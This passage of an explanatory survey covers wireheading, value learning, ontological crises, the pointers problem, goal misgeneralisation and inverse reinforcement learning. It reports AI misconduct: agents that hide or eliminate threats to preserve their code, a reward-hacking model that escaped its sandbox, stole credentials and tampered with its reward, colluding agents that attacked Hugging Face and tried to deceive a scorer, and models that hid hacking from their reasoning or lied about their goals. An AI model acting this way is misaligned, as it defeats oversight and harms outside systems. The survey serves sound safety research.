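Ranking raw observations leads to the same result. Suppose an agent's goal is a particular series of thermometer readings, and each step of delay halves the utility of reaching it. If heating the greenhouse takes ten steps and the box can fake the readings in seven, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2⁷⁻¹⁰, or 12.5%. This agent also has to blind itself, because the fake readings replace the real ones, whereas the reward maximiser can fake only the reward and keep observing the world.

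Ring and Orseau consider two more agents. One wants to predict its observations correctly, so it uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. The other wants observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. It avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the outside world from a box that repeats the agent's own program. But since it only wants to learn, it has no particular reason to keep tomatoes warm.

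A deluded agent may still be dangerous. When Ring and Orseau allow the environment to rewrite the agent's program, an agent that already receives the maximum reward has nothing to lose except the program that keeps the box switched on. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. They suggest that an agent whose goal is defined over its observations might first make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

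### Value learners

One repair is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function. Dewey proposed such agents, called value learners, in 2011. As Hibbard explains in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which depends on what it has observed. It scores a possible future history h by averaging over the pool:

score(h) = Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

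The probabilities depend on all of h, including evidence the agent has yet to collect. *value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a sandwich-delivery drone that has to judge each action by the utility function it will have afterwards. According to the post, value learners can't wirehead in the traditional sense of taking control of their own reward. The rule for updating the probabilities is part of the agent's definition, so there is no physical reward channel to seize.

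The agent may still be able to influence the evidence that the rule uses. Suppose the owner of the greenhouse is equally likely to want tomatoes or storage space. The agent can provide perfect storage, worth 1, but only a poor crop, worth 0.4. If it asks the owner and obeys, its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. If it can forge a note requesting storage, and its rule counts any note as proof, its expected utility is 1. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats this shift of evidence towards easily satisfied utility functions as a separate problem from direct wireheading. If the rule gives no weight to forged notes, forging one leaves the odds even. Clearing the greenhouse for storage then has an expected utility of only 0.5, so asking is better.

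Value learning also does not specify what each utility function in the pool ranks. If they all rank the agent's observations, the agent can learn the right one and then use the delusion box to satisfy it.

### States of the world model

Hibbard's model-based utility functions rank what the agent believes is happening, and not what it sees. The agent first infers the most probable model of its environment, q, from its actions and observations. It then averages utility over the possible sequences of internal states, z, that the model could have gone through:

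u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

If the agent in the greenhouse heats the thermometer, that heat will account for the high reading in the agent's model. Its estimate of the air temperature won't rise, so it gains nothing. This works only if the history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations. A reading of 22 degrees is evidence of warm air if the agent left the thermometer alone, but not if the agent wrapped it in a hot cloth.

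Hibbard gives an example with a true-or-false variable that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent earns 1 at each step if it correctly predicted the variable's value one step ahead. An agent that keeps observing the variable is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, which averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the delusion box permanently on, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

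Hibbard gives two such examples but no general proof. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* supports the broader conclusion that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world, excluding any delusion. Hibbard does prove that an agent won't replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy, provided that its discount is constant, the environment can't read or change its program, and it rewrites itself only for a strict gain. The agent judges every rewrite by its current utility function. For example, an agent that wants warm air expects less of it from a successor that wants high readings.

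These functions need an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned the model that the description must match. Hibbard imagines a function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must then match "John Smith" and "healthy" to things in its learned model, and it might find no match or several. This difficulty doesn't arise in chess because the designer can supply the whole model in advance. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work, but this assumes the agent will learn a model that fits them.

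### Whole histories

Hibbard's formula assigns a utility to each history, so a model-based utility function is one kind of utility function over histories. Histories are the most general option because the designer can rank both results and how the agent reached them. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function over histories, and prove that a best policy exists.

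Shah's construction shows the drawback of this freedom, since it gives a function over histories for any behaviour. A history also contains only what the agent did and observed. If the tomatoes behind the camera are dead but the record is the same as with living ones, the function must give both cases the same score. The designer can build in an inference from the record to what is behind the camera, but that requires a world model.

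Histories that break off cause another problem. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, so the probabilities of what comes next can add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be read as a chance of death. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the run before the reward arrives. The reward on step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking action 1 has an expected total reward of 1, compared with two-thirds for always taking action 2, so the agent chooses action 1.

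Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. Always taking action 1 is then worth −2, and always taking action 2 is worth −1/3 because death ends the losses, so the agent now prefers the action that may kill it. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work that found suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they also develop an interpretation in which it represents ignorance about what comes next. A designer who writes a utility function over histories has to choose between these interpretations, and the choice can change what the agent does.

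### When the world model changes

A utility function over model states has meaning only within an ontology, the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, that model may not contain atoms as basic objects, which would leave the function with nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

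A function over observations would survive the change, because the agent's sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejects this way out, since people who build an agent want it to change the world and a signal is only a proxy for those changes. He instead translates the old utility function into the new ontology, as follows:

1. Write each ontology as a model with a finite number of hidden states. For every action, the model gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. It also gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.
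2. Look for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and for a second map from old states to new ones.
3. Test the maps by prediction. Translate a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back. It should agree with what the new model predicts directly. Run the same test in the other direction, and test the sensor readings too.
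4. Adjust both maps until the total disagreement is as small as possible. De Blanc measures it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to.

Suppose φ maps a new state to an old state worth 1 with weight 0.7 and to an old state worth 0 with weight 0.3. The new state's utility is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

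De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten computer searches, each end of the new corridor mapped to the same end of the old one. The new second cell mapped to the old second, the new fourth to the old third, and the middle cell about half to each. The right-hand end therefore has utility 1 and every other cell has 0, as one would hope. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third cell, the new fourth cell would get 1 and the middle cell about 0.5.

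The method assumes that the agent's sensors and actions don't change, and the search is too slow for large models. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It also assumes, as a matter of value, that a new state deserves the utility of whichever old states play the same part in predictions, and that a partial match deserves partial utility.

Averaging makes sense if 0.7 is the probability that the old state holds. But φ measures how well states match for prediction, and a new state may be something definite that the old model did not include. Suppose a medical agent's old model has only two states, "alive" (worth 1) and "dead" (worth 0). Its new model adds permanent unconsciousness, which maps 0.7 to "alive" because the patient still has a pulse and breathes. The agent would then prefer certain permanent unconsciousness to a treatment that offers a 65% chance of full recovery and otherwise kills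 the patient, a preference few patients would share.

A method based on prediction can also miss a difference that matters. Suppose a new model distinguishes people from puppets that look and act exactly like them. Both states produce the same readings and respond to actions in the same way, so the method has no basis for giving them different utilities.

The method returns an answer even when the old goal was about something that doesn't exist. Suppose an agent believes that unhappy ghosts make the floor creak, and wants the ghosts to be happy. It then learns that damp timber causes the noise. Dry timber and happy ghosts both predict silence, so φ will pair them, and the agent will dry the floor. A person who stopped believing in ghosts would probably drop the goal. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values in such cases. This seems necessary because the two models don't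 show whether a goal should be translated or abandoned.

### The pointers problem

The same difficulty arises between a person and a machine if their world models differ, as John Wentworth describes in *The Pointers Problem*. People's values mostly concern latent variables, which a model infers rather than observes directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People want these things to actually be a certain way, not just to believe that they are. For example, someone may want a missing friend to be living happily, even though they will never find out whether the friend is.

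The problem is to determine what, if anything, in the world or in another agent's model corresponds to such a variable. A person's concept of a tree corresponds to a pattern that an alien could also discover, because examining one tree helps to predict others, whereas the concept of a ghost probably doesn't correspond to anything.

A designer can't avoid the problem by asking people to rank outcomes. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but only a few of the pictures show it, mostly as news reports. The person ranks those pictures low and doesn't notice the other genocides. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news. It has learned what makes people rate a world highly, which is different from what makes the world good.

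Asking people to rank the AI's actions doesn't help much either. People can't foresee all the effects of an action, and some actions may not fit their world model at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted a premodern thinker's. If the AI uses the person's model, it inherits the model's errors, but the person's utility function may be undefined in a better model.

Language models already use words such as "happy" and "healthy" competently, which is a good reason to think they have variables close to the ones people care about. But the designer still has to make the objective refer to those variables, and a model can agree with people about how to use a word in every familiar case and still disagree in a strange one.

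### Alien concepts and natural latents

Whether the pointers problem can be solved depends partly on how similar an AI's concepts will be to people's. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives a reason to expect them to differ. A self-driving car's model of streets and pedestrians fits inside its passenger's much larger model of the world. Hibbard contrasts the car with an imagined company server that talks to everyone through personal devices and learns how billions of people influence one another. He argues that human brains don't have enough neurons to understand the server's model, so people couldn't design it or build detailed safeguards into it.

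This shows that people may be unable to check a large model as a whole, but its parts could still be familiar. The variables in Hibbard's own example are friendships, business relations and the spread of ideas. A stronger reason for concern is that two theories can make exactly the same predictions with entirely different internal structures, a point the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised. A model that predicts well therefore may not use familiar concepts.

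Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, reply that concepts do seem to converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the likely meanings before they hear the word. Researchers find what appear to be representations of human concepts inside neural networks, and can successfully merge parts of different networks. Wentworth and Lorell then ask when one agent can be certain that another has the information needed to express the first agent's concept.

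Their theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the variable is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

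Temperature is an example. When a gas has settled to an even temperature, measuring the temperature of one portion also gives the temperature of another portion far away. Once that temperature is known, the positions of the molecules in one portion give almost no information about the positions of those in the other.

Bob may use any variable that meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of computing her variable from Bob's exactly when hers is a natural latent. Bob's variable must contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes the temperature if each part alone reveals it. Conversely, Bob may choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, and Alice's can be computed from each of them only if it meets the redundancy condition.

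The theorem also tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. The majority result is usually the same in both batches, so either batch nearly determines it. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

Many quantities have no natural latent behind them. The heights of two siblings are related through shared genes and upbringing, but you can't determine those shared influences from one sibling's height. Alice and Bob may each have a useful concept of the influences, but the theorem neither guarantees nor rules out a translation between their concepts.

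The requirement that both agents make the same predictions is a serious limit when one is a person and the other a more capable AI. The agents need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, so the guarantee may hold for room temperature even if they disagree about economics. It is least likely to apply to subjects in which the AI predicts much better than people do, which are the ones where people would most need a translation. The agents would also still have to find out which words refer to which latents, as Wentworth and Lorell point out. They expect many kinds of system to use natural latents, because these carry the least information that can connect two parts of the world, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

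In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) asks whether an alien mind could divide the world into concepts that ours can't express, and calls natural latents "a first answer". He also mentions "condensation", Eisenstat's work on how an agent's concepts form out of the state it uses to make predictions.

Someone writing a utility function can check each term in it against the two conditions. The greenhouse's air temperature passes if the air is well mixed, since a thermometer at either end would reveal it. A patient's consent might pass approximately, because the signed form and the patient's memory usually both record it, although a forged form would disagree with the memory. It is much harder to name two separate parts of the world that would each reveal whether a patient's life is going well by the patient's own standards.

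## Checking whether training produced the goal that was specified

Even if a designer specifies a goal in terms that still apply when the system's world model changes, the system may pursue something else. The reward function may not match what she wants, which researchers call reward misspecification. Or the reward function may be right, but the system learns to pursue something that merely coincided with reward during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation if the system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The designer has to rewrite a misspecified reward function, whereas a system that has misgeneralised needs more varied training.

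### Scoring the unwanted behaviour

To tell the faults apart, the designer can score the unwanted behaviour with the written reward function. The reward is misspecified if the score is high, and the agent has misgeneralised if the score is low even though it acted competently. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The corridor agent that stays in B forever to collect a bonus shows misspecification, because no other policy earns more. Mikulik's maze agent, which goes to red objects when the exit door is blue, has misgeneralised, because it would earn nothing from a reward for reaching the exit.

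An agent can also score badly because it is lost or stuck, which Langosco and colleagues call a capability failure.

| Score on the written reward | What the agent does | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | Something the designer doesn't want | Misspecified reward |
| Low | Competently pursues something else | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Low | Wanders, gets stuck or dies | Capability failure |

Langosco and colleagues also give "competently" an exact meaning. They compare two explanations of a path through a small grid, one in which an agent was heading for some square and one in which a "device", a fixed rule for moving that has no goal, produced the path. When an agent went to where the goal had been during training, its path was several million times more probable under the first explanation. When a policy had only memorised a route and got stuck after the starting square moved, the probability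 that it was an agent was 6.7%. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments, so in practice people judge competence by watching what the agent does.

An agent pursuing either the intended goal or the suspected one would score perfectly in training, so the designer has to test it in a situation where the two goals lead to different behaviour. She also needs a reward function that works in that situation. A game program can compute the reward for any position, but a reward model may mistakenly give an odd answer a high score, especially if training has pushed the policy towards the reward model's errors. That score would still show that the reward is misspecified, though someone has to judge the answer independently to notice the mistake.

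### The boat race

In a well-known case of a misspecified reward from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing video game in which the player collects points from checkpoints along the course. According to an Anthropic post on reward tampering, the agent maximised its score by endlessly circling the checkpoints and never finishing the race.

Suppose, for illustration, that the course has 20 checkpoints worth 10 points each and takes two minutes to finish, while a loop of three checkpoints that keep reappearing takes ten seconds. Finishing earns 200 points. Circling for two minutes earns 360 points (12 loops at 30 points each), and the agent can carry on afterwards. A learning algorithm that works properly should therefore find the loop.

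The designers wanted the boat to win and used points as a proxy for winning. Passing a checkpoint is normally a means to finishing, so this is also an example of the problem Marklund and colleagues describe, where rewarding the means leads an agent to pursue it at the expense of the end. More varied courses wouldn't have solved the problem as long as each contained a loop that gave more points than finishing.

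### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues produced the standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent trained on many computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In testing, the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

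The reward function was correct throughout, and running past the coin earned nothing. "Get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour in every training level.

Measuring this takes care, because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels. This is weak evidence of partial success, because a baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and continued to the right after passing it.

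Langosco and colleagues then varied how many training levels had a randomly placed coin. Randomising its position in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. That agent then found coins anywhere in a level, although it had never seen one in the left or middle during training.

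The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end rather than to "go right". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 trials, so "go right" is the better description.

The same agent contained a critic, a part of the network that estimates value and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just left of the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The intended goal was the coin, but the agent's moves followed a direction and the critic's estimates tracked the wall, so someone who inferred the agent's goal from those estimates would have been wrong.

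### Mazes, colours and keys

How much variation an agent needs in training depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A few varied examples are therefore not always enough, even though 2% made such a difference in CoinRun.

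In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent usually went for the gem (89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the line to reach it). This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines. The reward function had only been applied to yellow lines, never to a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, so training determined which the agent preferred, and the designer may not have noticed that this was left open.

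A third task produced a stranger goal. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening one used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in the top corner of the screen. The specified reward was only for opening chests, but the agent had learned to pursue the keys it needed to open them. Even "collect keys" doesn't quite describe its goal, since a human player wouldn't try to collect the picture of a key they already had.

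Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a proxy when it is simpler to recognise than the intended goal or when it comes up more often. Keys came up more often than rewards did. These tendencies can help a designer guess which proxies to look for, but they don't show which one a particular network has learned.

### A goal inside the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), by a group that included the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, looks for an agent's goal inside its network, which was trained on mazes with cheese near the top right corner. The researchers found eleven channels (grids of internal numbers laid over the image of the maze) that appeared to track where the cheese was. They then left the cheese in place and edited these channels as though it were on a different square.

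They measured the effect by the normalised probability that the network would take the path to the chosen square. Editing one channel was nearly as effective as editing all eleven, with average probabilities of 0.647 and 0.695 over all the open squares of 13 × 13 mazes. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have contained other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the researchers hadn't found.

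The edits are stronger evidence than watching the agent, because they change one internal quantity and leave the maze unchanged. They also show that saying the network "has" a goal is a simplification, because its preference for cheese was spread over several mechanisms. Deleting or redirecting the known ones would have left the others in place.

The CoinRun and maze agents were small, now dated networks that each learned a single game from its pixels, so they can't be used to estimate how often a current language model misgeneralises. They do show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward function is correct and its training record is perfect.

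### Reward as a training signal

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* treats reward as strengthening the computations that led to an action, which gives a reason to expect an agent's goal to differ from its reward. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin, which strengthens its computations about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn how the button works and be able to press it. Doing so would make it more inclined to press the button again, but its present motives give it no reason to start. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to, since a robot devoted to pressing buttons would leave the rubbish on the floor.

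Turner argues that keeping the policies that earn the most reward need not produce an agent that pursues reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object around, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such.

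Theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms arrive at the policy with the highest reward, but they don't prove that a trained agent will seek reward wherever it is. Turner points out that they assume conditions that real training doesn't meet. They describe an algorithm that eventually takes account of every reward in the environment, including an enormous one on the far side of the world. In practice, an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, and a reward it never encounters can't change its network.

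The essay shows that pursuit of reward doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what agents will learn. If pursuing reward and pursuing the task receive the same reward in every training situation, selection favours neither, and an agent could learn either. Faulty grading favours pursuing reward. When a program can pass its tests without working, an agent that reasons about the tests receives more reward than one that reasons only about the program.

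Language models also differ from the robot in the example because they are trained on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and benchmarks before reinforcement learning begins. They therefore already have computations about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet tried to analyse this case. He also limited the essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. He expected capable agents to have some weaker, secondary values concerning reward.

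He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, which makes the dispute testable.

### Models that act on how they expect to be graded

Anthropic set out to produce a model of roughly this kind in 2026. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* that its researchers gave a large Claude model extensive reinforcement learning in real training environments that allowed reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended. In simulated tests, this "Hacker-Opus" broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computer environment), stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function.

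Tampering comes closest to Turner's definition, because it raises the reward and leaves the task undone. Stealing an answer key is weaker evidence, since any agent that wants to pass might do it. Hacker-Opus also gave a researcher advice on building biological weapons when asked, which a desire for reward doesn't obviously explain unless the model expected compliance to score well. Anthropic regards the model as a plausible stand-in for what its training might produce if the company didn't work to prevent and detect hacking. The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can lead to such behaviour, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's released models behave this way.

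An unplanned case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

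The agents did not need an answer key, because within hours of setting up their message board they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concludes that the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

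The agents were wrong about the transcripts. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, and submitting the flag alone would have worked. The written scoring rule therefore can't explain the attack on its own. It had a fault, since a flag obtained by cheating would have scored well. But the agents went far beyond what the actual scorer required because they were acting on their beliefs about it. They were also in an evaluation, so no learning algorithm was using their scores to update their networks.

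Some of the agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. An agent that wanted only the highest score for itself wouldn't do this unless it expected something in return. The agents may have cared about solving the shared problem, or have carried over habits of teamwork from training. METR's evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

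Google's safety document for its Gemini 4 Argon model gives evidence that training can also make a model's written reasoning less revealing about reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes its account of a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the reward depended partly on the written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

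Asking the model about its goals is no more reliable. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to hack gave a friendly, reassuring answer about its goals, but wrote in its hidden reasoning that its real goal was to maximise reward. Even that statement is ambiguous, since "reward" could be the model's shorthand for doing well, or a term it picked up from texts about AI.

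### Separating what went together in training

A better check is to vary the features that always went together in training and see which one the behaviour follows. The randomly placed coin and the permeable wall both do this for a game. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, do it for language models. In training, a grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so a model that serves the developer and a model that serves the grader behave alike. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, set the two against each other:

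1. They pick two ways of writing a piece of code that both work, such as a for-loop and a list comprehension (a compact one-line alternative).
2. They train one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks which state that graders reward comprehensions and that the developer prefers for-loops.
3. They train a second copy on documents that state the reverse.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count the comprehensions.

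The "grader gap" is the share of comprehensions in the first copy minus the share in the second. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The method needs two copies because just mentioning comprehensions in the documents could make both copies use them more. If that raised both shares by ten points, the gap would still be 50. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

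Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. When they set the user, the developer and an invented EU regulation against one another, the gaps stayed small, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish without the tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or completion. This belief made little difference to the early version. A good score on an honesty test would therefore be weak evidence of how the late version would behave if it believed nobody was grading honesty.

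Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose tendencies they knew. An open model that another group had trained to hack rewards had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 before that training. Since the gap was positive even before the training, a positive gap alone doesn't show that a model hacks rewards. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's largest gap favoured the party it had been trained to please.

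These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks a grader wants. They don't settle the dispute over Turner's essay, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. Distinguishing the two would take a test in which approval no longer helped the other goal.

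Anyone who trains a system can adapt the procedure. The tester first lists what always accompanied reward, including accidental features such as a position on the screen, a colour or the presence of a grader. The tester then builds pairs of situations that separate one feature from the others but are otherwise as similar as possible, and keeps them easy enough that a capability failure can't explain the result. The tester also measures how often the behaviour would occur by chance, since an agent can hit the coin in passing, and repeats the test at several stages of training, since the o3 results changed between stages. If the behaviour follows the wrong feature, scoring it on the written reward shows whether to repair the reward or the training situations.

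The list can contain only features that someone has thought of. Langosco and colleagues knew to test for a wall because a person can see one. If a network relies on a quantity that has no name, the tester may separate every pair of features on the list and find that the behaviour follows none of them consistently. This wouldn't show that the system has no goal, because an unrecognisable goal could produce the same result. She would need to look for regularities in the behaviour itself or in the network.

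## Inferring a utility function from behaviour

A tester who has run out of suspected goals to check can work back from the agent's behaviour to a function that would explain it. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it starts from a policy, or a record of one in action, and looks for a reward function that the policy would maximise. But many functions usually fit, including some that express the same goal with different numbers and some that express opposite goals.

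### Working backwards from a policy

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the basic procedure, which assumes that the observer knows how the environment works and that the agent acts optimally. A policy is optimal exactly when the agent can't get more total reward by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. Each alternative action in each state therefore gives one inequality, and the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour are those that satisfy every inequality.

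Suppose an observer sees the agent in the three-cell corridor always move right, and knows its discount factor is 0.9. Let a, b and c be the unknown rewards for a step that ends in A, B or C. From B, moving right earns c, while waiting one step and then moving right earns b + 0.9c. The agent moves right immediately, so b is at most 0.1c. By the same comparison at A, a is at most 0.1b + 0.09c.

The true rewards of 0, 0 and 1 satisfy both inequalities. So do −1, −1 and 0, the rewards of an agent that wants nothing from C and only dislikes the corridor. Rewards of 0 everywhere also fit, because moving right is then as good as any other action. If all runs last equally long, a constant reward is consistent with every policy, because the agent gets the same total whatever it does. In the corridor the constant has to be 0, because the rewards stop when the agent reaches C.

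Ng and Russell choose among the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour by preferring one that makes the agent's actions clearly better than the alternatives. Martin's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the rule. For each state, the observer takes the gap in value between the agent's action and the next-best one. The observer then picks the reward function that maximises the sum of these gaps minus a penalty for large rewards, with a cap on the size of any reward.

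This rule doesn't recover the corridor's true rewards, which are 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. With rewards capped between −1 and 1 and a light penalty, it returns −1 for A, −1 for B and 1 for C. As the penalty grows, the reward for C is the first to drop to 0. No setting gives the true rewards, because negative rewards for A and B widen the gaps more than a positive reward for C does.

Ng and Russell also give a method for cases where the only data are recorded runs of the agent. The observer writes the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features and looks for weights under which the recorded runs outscore every policy tried so far. The observer then trains a new policy to maximise that reward, adds it to the comparison and repeats the process.

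Even a full policy may barely limit the reward weights. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example using a grid of white and shaded cells with a discount of 0.9, where the optimal policy implies only that the white weight is at most 0 and the shaded weight is at most 2.539 times the white one. A shaded cell could be three times as bad as a white cell or a thousand times as bad. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) therefore works with the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour.

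### Potential shaping

Two reward functions can differ in every number and still encode the same goal. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. At every step, charge the agent the potential of the state it leaves and pay it the discounted potential of the state it enters:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra payments add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

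Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, at the same discount, so only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy's expected total shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Changing the reward in this way is called potential shaping.

The table applies it to the corridor with Φ(A) = 5, Φ(B) = −3 and Φ(C) = 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
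|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (−3) − 5 = −7.7 |
| Stay at B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 |
| Move from B to C | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 3 = 4 |

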